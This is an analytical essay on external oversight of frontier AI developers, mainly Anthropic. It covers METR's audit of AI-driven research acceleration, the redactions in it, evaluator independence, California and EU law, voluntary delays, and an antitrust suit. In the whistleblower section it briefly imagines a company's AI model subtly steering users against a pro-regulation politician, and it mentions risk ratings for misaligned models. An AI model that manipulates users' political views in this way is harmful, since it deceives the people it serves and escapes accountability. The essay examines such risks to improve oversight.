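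*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report. A company that sets its own threshold can make it stricter or looser, and also decides when the threshold has been met.

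In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

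The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close Anthropic was to its own warning line. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

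METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

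Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in this project, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. That isn't certain, because the policy compares the current rate of progress with the fastest earlier rate, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's report may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

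When the plausible range is that wide, a threshold of 2 leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. Someone who asks "Must I believe we have crossed it?" can answer no for a long time without misreading any data. Anthropic could leave less room for judgment by fixing the calculation method in advance and acting once the middle estimate passes, say, 1.7.

### What METR could see

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

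Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a company's opinion of itself for questions like this. A large safety budget is one of the best credentials a developer can have, so its size is worth confirming.

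The public can see much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. The argument is plausible, and someone who wants AI to advance more slowly should take it seriously. Withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive and that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

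A second evaluator could read the same evidence under the same promise of secrecy and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would work like the back-checks in Gujarat and would reveal nothing to competitors. Congress could also demand the full report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

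The terms of METR's work have varied. METR (2026) drafted the September summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, but it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Such disclosure is valuable because it at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

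### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In November, Amodei wrote that the work had begun and that a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the industry. He now wants a law to require them.

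Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and calls the comparison with banking a malicious lie. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. He also traces part of METR's funding, through another organisation, to donors who have invested in Anthropic.

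He is right that METR has less authority than bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for the government, and banks can't dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. METR's small size is also a problem. The November project used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about one for every 2,100 Anthropic employees.

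But METR has disclosed problems that an evaluator there only for show would probably have kept quiet about, which suggests that its ties don't make it useless. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. It also disclosed in November that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

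The November finding is weaker evidence of independence, because it wasn't clearly bad for Anthropic. It came out two weeks before a share sale, and some investors would have been pleased to read that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before.

For the same reason, the understatement in August doesn't show that Anthropic was reasoning from self-interest. Saying "not yet" postponed the awkwardness of crossing its own threshold, but it also made its technology sound slightly less impressive. The August report also contained unwelcome news that a company wanting only to flatter itself would have left out. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had not been running on some conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor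 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

A longer record would be more informative. Suppose evaluators find ten errors or misleading statements in a company's risk reports over several years. If the company were merely careless, about half should make it look safer than it is and half less safe. Chance would make nine or more of the ten err on the safer side only about 1% of the time, so it would be a poor explanation for such a result. The result wouldn't distinguish motivated reasoning from deliberate spin, but both would need the same remedy.

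### Transparency and whistleblower laws

METR reads what Anthropic agrees to show it, but laws can require a company to disclose what it would rather withhold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

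SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This defence doesn't protect a liar, but a motivated reasoner easily meets the good-faith condition because she believes what she says, so much depends on whether a court thinks her belief was reasonable. It would be difficult to punish a company for a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2".

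The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that Anthropic had misled people would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken this law, they can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The company may not use a contract to prevent such reports or punish employees for making them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

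This would have helped some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. It also defines catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an engineer discovered that her company's assistant had been subtly steering users against a politician who wants to regulate AI, she would have found an abuse of power, but probably not a catastrophic risk. Other California laws protect people who report illegal acts, but it isn't clear that the steering would be illegal.

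The European Union's AI Act is stronger in some ways. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The act's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among those risks, so it comes closer than SB 53 to covering power over users. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year. The EU's general protections for whistleblowers also extend to breaches of the act from that August. But the Commission can't stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there.

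The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Older laws protect some whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects Anthropic employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, now that the company's shares trade publicly. An employee could use that protection if they think the company has misled investors about its safety, but not if they think it has described its power accurately and has too much of it.

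### Anthropic slows itself down

Some developers have voluntarily limited themselves. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after developing each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

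The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other things during the delay, so they will have better methods when the training starts.

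The 14-day wait would matter more if the company kept it in place as AI accelerated. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are uncertain. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has its own reason to call Anthropic's measures too small.

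If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model harder to steal, the benefit depends on the quality of that work, so two or three days is also the wrong measure of such a delay. Outsiders could judge the work better if the company said what it intended to fix and let an evaluator confirm in January that it had fixed it.

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. He could defend the difference, since a company loses ground by waiting only if its rivals don't wait too. But Anthropic decides how long it waits, whether a new model counts as a frontier model, and when the experiment ends. The wait would be closer to a precommitment if Anthropic needed the trust's consent to shorten it.

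Anthropic's message to investors is also in tension with its restraint. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit on the same process. The two positions are compatible if a law makes every company obey the limit. Without such a law, Anthropic will have to choose between slowing down and pursuing the plan it described to investors.

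### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies could avoid losing ground by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The consumers say this breaches the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

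The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow exemption from the law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, his policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the risk and went ahead, but they don't claim the safety concerns are fake.

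The suit is an obstacle even if it fails, because lawyers will advise executives to avoid such conversations. But the law behind it is a useful check, because courts have good reason to distrust competitors who say that competing less is in the public interest. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could save them money and protect their positions, and executives who benefited might sincerely believe they had agreed for everyone's safety.

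A developer could also find antitrust law convenient, because it lets her say that she would slow down if her rivals did but isn't allowed to ask them. One way to test her sincerity is to see whether she lobbies for an exemption that covers only talks about safety, with a government official present and the minutes published. A law limiting how fast companies can develop AI would avoid most of the problem, because they wouldn't have to agree with one another to slow down.

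### Would public checks give the state too much power?

The table compares the main checks now in place.

| Check | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The foundation's directors | The foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | OpenAI's safety work | The release of a model |
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Mostly what directors and managers report | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors |
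| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | A great deal, if Anthropic agrees | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | Voters | Taxpayers | Plans, incident reports and risk summaries | Little, but it can seek fines |
| European Commission | EU governments and parliament | Taxpayers | Documents and models it demands | Sales in Europe |
| Anthropic's own delays | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything | Anything, until Anthropic changes its mind |

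Only the two public authorities can act against a developer that hasn't agreed to the arrangement, and neither can stop it from training a model or using it internally. Amodei proposes letting the US government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally.

Critics can object that this moves power from companies to the state, which already has an army and police. A government that approves models could approve its friends' models first, or hint that a company would get a quicker answer if it helped with surveillance. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, officials wanted fewer limits than the company did, so the state isn't always the more cautious side. Amodei thinks governments are more likely than companies to use AI to seize power.

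This objection is serious, even though developers benefit from it. Officials who can stop a model don't necessarily control it, which partly answers the objection. A health inspector, for example, can close a restaurant but can't choose the menu or eat there free. Corrupt inspectors do demand free meals, so cities publish their hygiene rules and let owners appeal. Amodei wants any power to block models to come with a well-defined process, so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions.

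Legislators can also divide the power. One agency could license the evaluators and assign them at random, the evaluators could publish what they find, and a court could hear appeals. A president who wanted to punish a company would then need several independent people to cooperate. Disclosure rules carry even less risk, since a company's critics and competitors get the same information from a published safety plan as the government does.

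Governments already influence AI companies through contracts, export rules and private pressure, mostly without having to give reasons, so leaving the law as it is wouldn't keep the state out. A formal power with published criteria could give officials less room for abuse than they have now, if it replaced some of the informal pressure instead of adding to it.

Lifland expects many huge problems with letting the government block models, but still thinks it better than trusting companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own work. This view is persuasive where courts are independent and voters can remove a government, but much less so where one party controls both the regulator and the judges. Officials are also prone to believe that they can be trusted with power, so an agency that can block a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether its decisions were right.
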